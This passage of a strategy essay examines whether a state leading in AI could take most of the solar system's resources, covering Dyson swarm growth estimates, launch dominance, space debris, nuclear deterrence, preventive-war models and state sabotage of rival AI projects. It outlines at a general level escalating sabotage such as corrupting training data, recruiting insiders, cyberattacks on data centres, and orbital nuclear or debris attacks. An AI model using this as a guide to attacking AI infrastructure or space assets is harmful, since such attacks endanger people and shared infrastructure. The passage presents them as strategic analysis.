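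States mostly follow such rules because they need something from one another. The ITU's rules would probably last longest, because even a very rich leader would want clear frequencies near Earth, and a laggard with a few powerful transmitters could still jam them. Seabed rules depend on the leader needing foreign buyers and partners, so they would weaken as its own industry grew. A mine in the asteroid belt that supplied the leader's factories in space would need almost nothing from anyone on Earth.

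The law could still matter before the leader reached that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if exclusive grabs of space resources clearly violated international law. A clear rule would draw a line on the growth frontier, which otherwise has none, and the laggard could present itself as defending the status quo. The rule would also give other states a common reason to act, for example by cutting off trade while the leader still needed their chips or machines. States would have to agree on it early, when none of them was sure of being the leader. Under the present treaty, a leader could take most of what it could reach and plausibly maintain that it had broken no law.

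## Whether a first mover could take most of the solar system

The law would let a leader take most of what it could reach in space, where there is far more to take than on Earth. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If the laggard used all the sunlight that reaches Earth and other states used the rest of the Sun's output, the laggard would have more than 8,000 times as much energy as everyone uses today, but only about one part in two billion of the total.

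Davidson says in the Forethought essay that harnessing all this sunlight could raise output a billionfold, assuming raw materials don't run short. Energy isn't the same as wealth, and nobody knows what people would do with so much energy. But even if output rose only a thousandfold, the laggard's final share would depend almost entirely on φ, the fraction of the frontier it gets.

Energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach the Sun's full output. The sunlight that reaches Earth could supply at most the first 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, this would take about 44 years, and at one a month it would take less than four.

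### How industry could spread beyond Earth

Rockets could not carry enough equipment from Earth to catch much of the Sun's light. Serious proposals instead send a small amount of equipment that builds more from local material. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting on the Moon. People on Earth would remotely operate the first machines, which would make cruder machines out of lunar soil and ice. Each generation would make a better one, until the Moon could produce its own robots and electronics.

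In a model by Metzger and colleagues, 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes, including 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes from Earth, the total could reach as much as 40,000 tonnes, with 100,000 robots. A few decades later, this industry could have millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States. They call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and running the machines from Earth.

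The hardest part is making every component locally, which engineers call closure. Computer chips are light and the machines that make them are heavy and complicated, so the industry could import chips from Earth, but only while it is small. An industry of a million tonnes that makes 99% of its own mass still needs 10,000 tonnes of imports to double in size. Metzger and colleagues conclude that even the chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

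Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how quickly a much more ambitious project could grow. Machines would take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. Solar panels on Mercury would power the first mines and launchers, and the launchers would throw material into space. Factories there would make it into collectors, which would beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining. The calculation assumes that:

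- the project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels;
- a third of the sunlight that falls on a collector reaches Mercury as useful energy;
- a tenth of that energy goes into launching material, at about nine megajoules per kilogram;
- half of the material is suitable for collectors;
- turning material into working collectors takes five years.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts. It delivers 3,000 watts to Mercury, of which 300 are used to launch about a tonne of material a year. Half of that material is usable, and collectors weigh about four kilograms per square metre, so a tonne makes about 135 square metres of new collector. New collectors take five years to start working, after which each square metre powers the launch of material for another 135 every year. Once successive batches overlap, total power doubles about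 every eight months.

On these assumptions, Armstrong and Sandberg found that the machines would finish taking Mercury apart in just over 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four. Starting with a tenth as many panels would add only a little over two years. Changing the five-year delay would have a larger effect. By the same arithmetic, the job would take over 50 years with a ten-year delay and about ten years with a one-year delay.

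Armstrong and Sandberg asked what known physics allows, and assumed that machines could eventually do any task that people can. They were not forecasting what anyone could do 31 years from now. They thought it plausible that humans would have such technology within a few millennia. The writers who expect an industrial explosion think AI could provide it much sooner.

### What could slow it down

The clearest flaw in the Mercury calculation is its treatment of heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that the beamed energy would warm the planet, which can lose heat only by radiating it. If the Sun's entire output went to Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. Much of Mercury's rock and metal melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000. Heat would start to limit the machines after roughly two decades, and the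 rest of the job would take decades to millennia longer than planned.

At 2,000 kelvin, for example, Mercury can radiate about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. If the machines used that much power to lift material, they would need about 850 years to take the whole planet apart. This delay would do little to help the lagging state, because even when limited to that power, the leader would be using about 400 times as much energy as reaches Earth from the Sun.

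The leader could also use much less material. Armstrong and Sandberg's reflectors contain as much metal as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Collectors a hundredth as thick would need 1% of Mercury, and lifting that much at 2,000 kelvin would take about 14 years instead of 850.

Asteroids are another possible source of material. They are small and scattered, so they shed heat more easily, and launching material from them takes very little energy. According to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), the asteroid belt contains about three billion billion tonnes of material, compared with 330 billion billion tonnes in Mercury. The belt's material would be enough for a complete swarm only if the collectors were very thin.

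Distance would cause more trouble in the asteroid belt than on the Moon. A radio signal takes under three seconds to reach the Moon and return, so people on Earth can operate machines there. A round trip to the belt can take an hour, so machines there would have to work largely by themselves. Cargo would take months or years to travel between the belt and the inner solar system. But long journeys don't necessarily rule out fast growth. In the Mercury calculation, power doubles every eight months despite the five-year wait, because each batch of collectors is so much larger than the last.

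Frequent breakdowns could stop growth altogether. If a robot factory builds its own mass in new equipment every year, but the equipment lasts only a year on average, all of its output goes to replacing what it loses. Machines in space have to survive radiation, dust and extreme temperatures without a nearby supplier of spare parts. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), which also relies on self-replicating equipment, notes that earlier lunar designs needed remote operators at first and periodic supplies from Earth. Self-replication is probably the most uncertain part of the scheme, because nobody has built a factory that copies itself even on Earth.

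### A proportional share or nearly everything

Davidson calls his second route to dominance the Grabbing New Resources Argument. If every state takes new resources in proportion to its output, no state's share changes, but dividing them this way makes a temporary lead permanent.

If the first arrival can take nearly everything, a leader with 60% of world output might end up with more than 99.9% of resources. Davidson thinks the leader could then plausibly secure everything beyond the solar system too. He considers winner-takes-all dynamics plausible but does not claim to know whether they exist.

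Even if space is divided in proportion to output, the laggard's share depends heavily on when the division happens. Suppose the laggard produces 20% of world output today, 2% at the height of the leader's boom, and 20% again once it has caught up. A division at the height of the boom would give it a tenth of what it would get today or after catching up. The boom is also when the leader would be most able to expand into space, so the laggard would do best to reach an agreement beforehand. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (10 November 2026) covers how the prospect of American dominance in space could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race happens.

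Without an agreement, ordinary growth might produce something close to winner-takes-all. On Earth, the others catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology, but a leader in space that keeps growing until its collectors catch all the sunlight leaves the others none to grow with. If both states follow the Mercury calculation, with power doubling every eight months, and the race ends when their collectors together catch all the Sun's light, a laggard that started one year late would have 26% of the light. A laggard that started three years late would have 4%, and one that started five years late would have 0.6%.

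In this example, the leader takes 99.4% of the Sun's energy without touching anything that belongs to the laggard. But five years is a long time for a government to wait when it can see what is happening and has the technology to respond. If the laggard were only seven months behind, which is how far Chinese AI models have trailed American ones on average, it would get about 35%. The laggard's share would collapse only if it started years later, began with far less equipment, or could not reach space.

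### Whether Earth would decide the matter first

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, divides the contest for control of the long-term future into three stages. In the first, one actor might dominate Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the solar system, where one actor might gain control of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm. If nobody wins there either, the contest moves to the galaxy.

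Stone guesses that the stage on Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term outcome and the solar system almost all of the rest. Stone gives the galaxy little weight because anyone who controlled the Sun's energy could send spacecraft to other stars before their rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching small self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. Stone thinks work on a Dyson swarm could start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, but calls the construction time a subjective opinion.

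Davidson, in reply to Stone, doubted that the second stage adds much. He argued that the economy could grow by so many orders of magnitude on Earth that superexponential growth could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage without expansion into space, though he added that he might be wrong. He also couldn't tell whether Stone's first-mover advantage came from anything specific to space or only from the same superexponential growth continuing there.

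The numbers support Davidson if growth is superexponential and the leader's technology doesn't spread. In his equation, a leader that starts with an economy 50% larger than the laggard's has about 98% of their joint output by the time the leader's economy has grown a hundredfold. Earth probably gets enough sunlight for that much growth, so expanding into space would mainly make the leader's dominance permanent.

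If the laggard can copy the leader's technology, however, there may be no winner on Earth, and space could decide the outcome. The first mover in space might not be the leader on Earth. Stone argues that a state far behind economically could overtake the leader by investing heavily in a Dyson swarm early. A swarm that caught only a thousandth of the Sun's light would collect about two million times as much energy as falls on Earth. The Forethought podcast discusses a similar case, in which China's industry outgrows America's on Earth, and whether American strength in space would compensate.

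Stone replied to Davidson that space might have its own first-mover advantages, such as the chance to shut rivals out or defend the best resources. Forethought lists others: launch capacity, scarce orbits, more chances to learn from experience, better space robots, and material that never has to leave Earth.

### Launch capacity and early experience

Countries' access to space is already far out of proportion to the size of their economies. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) calculate in *Outsourcing the final frontier* that SpaceX launched close to 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2014. SpaceX also launched 94% of the American total, which implies that American rockets carried about 85% of the world's, while the United States produces a quarter of world output.

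SpaceX got so far ahead by reusing its rockets. Reuse pays only if a company launches often, and for decades high prices had kept demand too low. SpaceX created its own demand with the Starlink satellites, which accounted for 72% of its launches in 2025. Frequent launches gave it experience and lowered its costs, which let it put up more satellites, and the satellites earned money for better rockets. Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude that this cycle makes it harder each year for rivals to catch up.

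Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of world launch capacity once Starship, its giant reusable rocket, is flying. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026) and deployed satellites on its next flight, in November. SpaceX had planned to recover both stages on the November flight, but a problem forced the booster down in the Gulf of Mexico (EconoTimes, *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf*, 2026). The 99% figure presumably depends on SpaceX flying Starship often and cheaply, which it has not yet shown it can do.

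Countries other than the United States could fall to 1% of world launch capacity without launching any less than they do now. The world put about 2,000 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2024, according to Forethought's research note *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Moorhouse, 2025). If other countries launched 15% of that, they launched about 300 tonnes. If they kept launching 300 tonnes a year while the American payload grew about 17-fold, the American share would reach 99%. At 150 tonnes per Starship, that would take about 200 American flights a year.

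Three hundred tonnes a year in low Earth orbit is far more than the 12 tonnes that Metzger and colleagues would land on the Moon over 20 years. Only a fraction could reach the lunar surface, but that fraction would probably be enough to start an industry there, so a laggard with 1% of launch capacity could enter the race.

Entering the race would not be enough to win a large share, though. If both states sent all the equipment they could on the same day, and it grew at the same rate, a laggard that started with 1% of the equipment would still have 1% when all the sunlight had been claimed. If equipment doubled every eight months, the laggard would need to start about four and a half years before the leader to make up for its 99-to-1 disadvantage. An early start would help less if equipment in space kept needing parts from Earth, because launch capacity would limit growth the whole time.

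Early experience could give the leader a more lasting advantage. AI researchers can test a new program in minutes, but it takes much longer to find out whether a mining robot will survive three years on an asteroid. A state that began earlier would have seen more of its machines fail and had more time to fix them. The laggard could still learn a good deal by watching the leader, and it might buy or steal some of its designs.

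The United States has most of the world's launch capacity now, but it may lose that lead before it can turn it into a permanent share of the solar system. That would take self-replicating industry, which nobody has yet. If this industry is another 15 years away, rivals will have that long to develop their own reusable rockets.

Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX to the European companies that dominated trade with Asia from the 16th to the 19th century. In their data, Portugal's share of shipping on the route round Africa peaked in the 1570s, the Dutch company's in the 1710s and the English company's in the 1820s. Each eventually lost its dominant position. Unlike with Asian trade, an early leader in space could capture nearly all the sunlight before anyone replaced it, but only if it built the swarm of solar collectors while it was still ahead.

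### Orbits and material that need not leave Earth

Near Earth, a first mover can fill the most useful orbits and radio frequencies, as SpaceX is doing with Starlink. Marcuzzi and Terzi say this makes it harder for latecomers to enter. These orbits and frequencies could be worth a lot of money to communications companies, but they are only a tiny part of the solar system.

Orbits around the Sun have far more room, but the light is limited, and a collector close to the Sun shades everything directly behind it. Stone therefore expects a race towards the Sun, which would end when the heat became too expensive to handle or melted the collectors. An inner swarm also needs less material, because a collector at half the distance from the Sun catches the same light with a quarter of the area.

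This may not favour whoever arrives first. A latecomer with collectors that tolerate more heat could build closer to the sun than the leader's swarm and take the light the leader had been using. The leader would keep its advantage only if it had already taken the innermost practical orbits or could prevent others from building there, perhaps through an agreement or force.

A leader with mines and factories on the Moon could expand through space for a fraction of what a newcomer would pay to bring the same equipment from Earth. In the research note, Moorhouse puts the minimum energy needed to reach low Earth orbit from the ground at about 32 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 2.8 to escape the Moon's gravity. The practical difference is larger, because a rocket leaving Earth also has to push through the atmosphere and carry a lot of fuel just to lift the rest of its fuel.

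The newcomer could send a small seed and let it grow instead of matching all that equipment from Earth, but it would have to accept the delay. Stone estimates that a first mover's array would be about 80 times its original size after four years and 150 times after five, so a newcomer that wanted to draw level immediately would have to send 80 or 150 times as much as the first mover did. If the first mover had spent $500 million on its array, catching up after four years would cost $40 billion. A large state could afford that, but the cost would rise the longer it waited.

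These advantages reinforce one another. A leader with cheap launches can start with more equipment, learn what works sooner, and reach the point where it no longer needs launches. None of them guarantees that the leader will take nearly everything, but together they could easily give it a share of the solar system much larger than its share of world output, especially if the laggard hesitates for several years.

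### Locking rivals out

A leader's surest way to get almost all of the solar system would be to stop anyone else from leaving Earth. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether the United States could use its launch lead to do this.

Moorhouse's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, published by Forethought, examines one way this might happen. A first mover might establish itself beyond Earth, then fill the orbits around Earth with debris so that nobody could follow for many years. Satellites travel so fast that even small fragments can destroy them, and each collision creates more fragments. If collisions created debris faster than it fell back to Earth, they could set off a runaway process called Kessler syndrome.

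Moorhouse concludes that an accidental cascade could make satellites very expensive to operate but would not trap anyone on Earth, because a rocket bound for deep space passes through the debris in about eight minutes, while a satellite spends years in it. He estimates that debris would now destroy about one such rocket in two million. In a very pessimistic case, with debris 500,000 times as dangerous as today's, about 78% of rockets would still get through, so a state would have to launch about 28% more of them to get the same number through.

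Deliberate debris worries him more, since someone could design it to do as much damage as possible. He thinks it could make the most useful orbits unusable for satellites. But he doubts it would stop launches to deep space, except under worst-case assumptions, because today's rockets have little shielding and engineers could add much more. The attempt would also be hard to hide, and other states would have time to resist it or send their own spacecraft before the route closed.

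A leader that used debris to block access to space would also wreck its own satellites and turn the rest of the world against it. Moorhouse argues that a leader able to defeat the resulting coalition could probably have dominated Earth directly, without the debris. A first mover already self-sufficient on the Moon would be harder to stop, but he thinks blocking Earth's orbits from there would be much less practical. In a comment thread, *Could space debris block access to outer space*, he says he now considers deliberate debris "much less of a big deal" for long-run strategy than he did before investigating it.

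His findings don't rule out other methods, such as shooting down rockets as they climb. Some missile defences try to hit nuclear missiles at the same stage, and the planned American system, Golden Dome, includes space-based interceptors for this purpose. Parrack and Davidson discuss how these would work. A leader that could reliably intercept climbing missiles might also be able to stop rockets bound for the Moon. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to break nuclear deterrence from space but to refrain from using it.

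The argument about the laggard's share assumes that the leader can take most of the frontier without attacking anyone. Under that assumption, the leader can build more collectors than a rival, even if the rival ends up with almost none. It can also refuse to sell the rival rockets or carry its cargo, since the rival remains free to build its own rockets. The assumption fails if the leader destroys a rival's rockets or other spacecraft, makes its routes unusable, or threatens to do either.

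Some cases are harder to classify. A leader that builds collectors in empty space takes light that others might have used later. If it builds them in front of a working foreign collector, it cuts off power that another state depends on, much like damming a river upstream. A very large safety zone around a mine could be peaceful while other states choose to respect it, but stop being peaceful once the leader fires on a visitor.

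A laggard has no obvious act to deter when the leader builds its ten-thousandth collector, but an attack on one of the laggard's own rockets is a single, visible act. A threat to punish such an attack would defend a freedom to launch that every state now has. The leader could take a very large share by being years ahead, but if it needed force to get the rest, the laggard would have a much clearer reason to threaten retaliation.

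## Whether the laggard could stop the expansion by threats

A nuclear-armed state can threaten to retaliate for anything, including events millions of kilometres from its territory. If the leader opened mines in the asteroid belt, the laggard might be unable to reach them, but most of the leader's citizens would presumably still live in cities that a missile can reach in about half an hour. The laggard could threaten to destroy some of those cities unless the leader stopped expanding or handed over part of what it had taken, and it would need no new weapons or presence in space to do so.

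A leading state that earned 99% of its income off Earth would still care about a nuclear attack. It could lose every city and still own far more than the laggard, but its government and most of its people would be in those cities. The laggard could certainly do enough damage to matter to the leader, but it is much less clear that it could gain anything by threatening to do so.

### What such a threat would need

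The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was unusually well suited to a nuclear threat. American aircraft had photographed the Soviet missile sites, so both sides knew what the dispute was about. The sites were so close to Florida that Moscow could believe Washington would run a large risk to get rid of them. The Soviet Union could also comply by taking the missiles down and shipping them home.

A threat against the leader's expansion would likewise need a line both sides can see, a stake worth the risk, and a demand the leader can meet. Expanding in small steps weakens all of these. Schelling compares the problem to forbidding a child to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, stands up, then wades about, and before long its parents are asking it not to swim out of sight. A leader could survey an asteroid, drill a test hole, leave the drill behind, and add a small refinery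 the following year. The laggard would have little reason to start a war over any one of these steps, especially after tolerating the one before.

A demand that the leader stop growing would also be compellence, and Schelling observed that compellence often works only if the punishment starts first and continues until the other side complies. The threatening state must therefore be able to bear the punishment for that long too, which rules out a nuclear strike on a city.

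Narrower demands would be easier to meet and to check. The laggard could ask for a yearly limit on the tonnage each country launches, or for the right to buy cargo space on the leader's rockets at the price the leader's own companies pay. The leader might agree to sell the cargo space, since it would earn money. But the cargo space would help the laggard only if it had useful machines to send.

### Land seized without a war

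States have often expanded in small steps on Earth. Political scientists call such a step a fait accompli. One side changes the situation without asking, and its rival must accept the change or start a fight over it. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state took territory this way, but only 13 public threats that made another state hand territory over. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on gaining ground gradually, cites this ratio of about nine to one as a reason to study faits accomplis more closely.

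The ratio leaves out the failures on both sides, so it can't show which method is more likely to work. Many seizures fail, because in about two-thirds of cases the victim tries at once to take the land back, and most of those attempts succeed. Miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which describes Altman's book *Taking Territory* on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024.

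Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found that before 1945 governments often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid a war, increasingly choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Asteroids have no inhabitants or garrisons, and no other state owns them, so the leader's first mine would be less likely to provoke a war than most of the seizures in Altman's data.

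However, the stakes in those cases were mostly small. Most involved small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration of mountainous regions, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A state that loses a small island can usually expect to keep the rest of its territory, but a laggard that accepted the leader's first few mines might be giving up most of the world's future wealth. It therefore has a better reason to resist early than the victims had.

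*Salami Tactics* uses a mathematical model of the rival's choice to show that the method is most attractive when retaliation would seriously harm the rival and the change takes few resources to make but is hard to undo. It also helps if the rival is not too afraid of what comes next and the first gain opens the way to others. An expansion into space would meet nearly all these conditions. The laggard would risk nuclear war by retaliating, it might have no means of removing a distant mine, and each mine would supply material for more.

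Fear of later losses could lead the laggard to resist even a small first one. In the model, a rival accepts a loss if the harm from retaliating would exceed the value of the present and future influence it expects to save. Suppose a laggard hopes for a fifth of a frontier worth nine times today's wealth, and the first asteroid is worth a thousandth of today's wealth. The share it hopes for is worth 1.8 times today's wealth, or 1,800 times as much as the asteroid. A laggard that feared losing that share would take the first mine very seriously.

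The leader would try to calm that fear. It could describe each project as limited and commercial, and let private companies go first. Private initiative helped the United States take Florida from Spain in the 1810s. American settlers in West Florida rebelled in 1810, and the United States annexed the area about a month later.

Schelling also warned that small steps don't always avoid a response. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba bit by bit until the United States reacted, and he thought the Korean War might have begun as an incident meant to be too small to bring the Americans in. He suggested that a state unable to lay a reliable tripwire might deter some intrusions by occasionally overreacting. The laggard could disable one of the leader's probes now and then, with no clear rule about which one.

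*Salami Tactics* recommends that the defender leave the decision to escalate to the expanding state. In space, the laggard could do this by landing small, cheap machines on the most valuable asteroids before the leader arrived. The leader would then have to work around them or push them aside, and pushing them aside would be a visible act against someone else's property. A small lander would offer weak protection, though, because the Outer Space Treaty gives everyone free access to the rest of the asteroid. It also wouldn't reserve any sunlight for the laggard.

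Slow pressure can work where a sudden threat would not. In June 1945, French troops refused to leave the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which de Gaulle hoped to annex. As Schelling recounts, President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it left, rather than threatening to drive it out, and the army withdrew. China applied similar pressure in 2025 by tightening controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and electronics. In the truce that followed, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Such pressure is much more credible than a nuclear threat, but it lasts only as long as the leader needs the supplies.

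### Why a state in decline might fight early

If the laggard's bargaining power will shrink, it might do better to fight now than to wait. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began for this kind of reason. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), quotes Taylor and asks why the two sides don't settle instead. War destroys things both sides want, so some division of those things should leave both better off than fighting.

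Fearon argues that the rising state cannot commit itself to the settlement. It would promise its rival a generous share in the future to avoid a war today. But it will be stronger when the time comes to hand over that share, and no authority above the two states can make it keep its promise. The declining state foresees this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

A two-period example shows how this applies to the laggard. World output is 1 now and 9 later. A war now would secure the laggard 30% of output in both periods, at a cost of c. Without a war, the most the leader can give the laggard is all of today's output, because nobody will believe a promise about later output.

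| | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Laggard's gain from war | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3 − c |
| Laggard's gain from peace, at most | 1 | about 0 | 1 |

War pays only if 3 − c > 1, so c must be less than 2, or twice today's world output.

Suppose c is 0.5, so that war would leave the laggard with 2.5. The leader could match this by giving the laggard all of today's output and a sixth of later output. The leader would keep 7.5, whereas war would leave it with 7 minus its own costs, so a slightly more generous offer would make both sides better off than fighting. But in the later period, the leader would have little reason to hand over the sixth. The laggard could threaten war again, but the leader would by then be much stronger.

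Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides could save by not fighting. In his version of preventive war, Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

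Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause one. If war destroys 40%, the shift has to exceed 67 points. If war destroys half or more, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so in this model nobody starts a preventive war that destructive, however fast they are declining.

Nuclear retaliation has the same effect in the two-period example, because it pushes c far above 2. A country destroyed by nuclear weapons cannot collect its 30%, so it loses the whole gain of 3, in addition to the lives lost. A bigger frontier would not change this. If later output were 99, the war could secure 30 and would be worthwhile at any cost below 29, but a destroyed laggard would lose all 30.

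The laggard might hope to make a limited attack without provoking nuclear retaliation. Say that the attack costs it 0.5 if the leader holds back, and that its government counts the country's destruction as a loss of 20. If q is the chance of destruction, the attack is worthwhile on average only if

2.5(1 − q) − 20q > 1

so q must be below about 7%. The leader's arsenal therefore protects its growth as well as its cities, unless the laggard can find an effective form of attack that is very unlikely to end in nuclear war.

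The most doubtful assumption in the example is that a war could secure a share of future output. If the laggard won 30% of today's output but nothing later, it would end up with 0.3 − c, worse than the most generous peace even if the war cost nothing. To match that peace, a costless war would also have to secure about 8% of later output. The laggard would then need to capture the leader's AI industry, or destroy it and stop the leader from rebuilding while keeping its own industry alive. After a large nuclear exchange, a third country might well take the lead in AI, or later output might never reach 9.

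The example also overstates the value of peace to the laggard, because no leader would hand over all of today's output. If the laggard kept only its own output of 0.2 in each period, peace would be worth 0.4 and war would be worthwhile at any cost below 2.6. That limit is still below the 3 it would lose by being destroyed. The example also treats extra output as equally valuable however much a country already has, which exaggerates the appeal of gambling for a larger economy.

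Deterrence also removes part of the usual motive for preventive war. A declining state normally fears that its rival will attack it later and take what it has. A laggard that trusts its second-strike capability has little reason to fear this, so it would be fighting mainly over wealth it has never had.

finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, proposes that rivals instead agree to share future resources while neither knows who will come out ahead, although such a deal would need some new means of enforcement.

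### Sabotage of AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way to interfere with a rival's progress that might carry less risk of nuclear war. They argue that great powers will sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If every state expects this, none will try to build it alone. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

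Under one proposal, a lagging state would respond to a rival's AI project with increasingly severe measures, beginning with spying. It could then sabotage the project covertly by corrupting training data or recruiting insiders, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If this failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power supply, and then fire missiles at the data centres or threaten other targets. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still reach them.

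A few large data centres would be a much more practical target for the laggard than the whole expansion. They are easier to find and attack than thousands of robot factories, and their owners cannot scatter them across the solar system. A cyberattack that ruins a training run kills nobody and might even look like an accident, so the leading state could hardly respond by destroying cities.

But the proposal depends on how the rival understands the danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a nuclear-armed state might risk a limited attack on a superintelligence project because the project threatened the state's ability to retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* also finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and traces it especially to the commitment problem. If the laggard expected to keep its deterrent and lose only its relative economic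 size, it would have a weaker motive to attack than the one Katzke and Futerman describe.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely mutual assured AI malfunction is to work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. The estimate has three premises:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
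- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If China does this, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are Delaney's own judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

Delaney defines China's loss of power as either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power. A rival's peaceful growth could cause only the second. A Chinese government that expected its deterrent to keep it in office might therefore be less willing to attack than Delaney's figures imply.

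Delaney also argues that vague threats can deter the United States even if it adds computing power gradually, so that no single increase gives China a reason to attack. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country ever would. China could also make its limits clearer as it went along by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

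The value of a six-month delay depends on how fast output is growing. If a laggard were seven months behind on the same growth path, and sabotage held the leader back for six months while the laggard kept growing, the lag would shrink to one month. The laggard's share of their joint output would rise from 40% to about 49% if output doubled every year, and from 0.8% to 33% if it doubled every month.

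Those gains assume that the laggard keeps developing its own AI. Delaney thinks that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, and that China would probably have to accept limits on its own work to get a settlement. If both countries stopped for six months, the laggard would still be seven months behind when they resumed, so an agreement to slow down would help it only if it used the time to catch up in something else, such as chips or rockets.

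Sabotage would also get harder as AI spread. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. But the AI that ran an industrial explosion would be spread across factories, power stations and mines, so attacking it would mean attacking the leader's economy. Delaney warns that the leader might see such an attack as more serious than the laggard intended. The laggard would probably have to act before the factories multiplied, when it could only forecast its own loss.

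Hendrycks and colleagues note that early in the nuclear age the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, even though China then had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A laggard facing a leader with a large arsenal would have far more reason to hold back.

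### Nuclear and debris attacks in orbit

An attack on satellites might also seem less dangerous than one on the leader's territory, because few people live in orbit. The best evidence of what a nuclear explosion in space can do is Starfish Prime, a test on 9 July 1962 in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. The explosion also filled part of the Earth's magnetic field with fast electrons, which formed an artificial radiation belt.

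Over the following months, the radiation disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit, although the United States had not aimed at any of them. They included several American satellites and Ariel 1, the first British satellite. The radiation also damaged Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test.

Low Earth orbit now holds thousands of satellites. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites there, which Russia denied. Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Dossier*, treat a nuclear explosion in low Earth orbit as a real danger. The issue's editors say such an explosion was almost unthinkable until recently.

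Such an attack would harm the leader much more than a laggard with few satellites. North Korea has almost none, and Russia has far fewer than the United States. China has more to lose, and the amount would grow each year if it built the huge constellations it has planned. Any attacker could also lose the low-orbit satellites it uses to watch the leader's forces, just when it most needed to know whether the leader was about to retaliate. Every other country with satellites would have a reason to join the leader's side.

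Debris is also indiscriminate. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track, many of which stayed in orbit for years. A laggard could do this repeatedly without using a nuclear weapon. But Moorhouse found that fragments that ruin an orbit for satellites would probably not stop rockets that pass through it quickly.

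The same is broadly true of radiation. A spacecraft on its way to the Moon would cross an artificial belt in hours at most, while a satellite could spend years in it. Refuelling might be the most vulnerable part of the journey. SpaceX plans to refuel Starship in low Earth orbit before sending it to the Moon, so fuel depots and tankers would spend much longer in the radiation. Engineers could shield the electronics or move the depots, but this would take time and add weight.

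The leader would find it hard to make a believable threat of nuclear retaliation on cities for an attack that killed nobody on the ground, and here that difficulty would help the laggard. The leader could still respond in other ways, such as destroying the laggard's satellites and shooting down its rockets. If the laggard set off its weapon above the leader's territory, the electromagnetic pulse could wreck the power grid, and the leader would have much stronger grounds to treat the explosion as an attack on its homeland.

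### How long the leader would depend on launch sites

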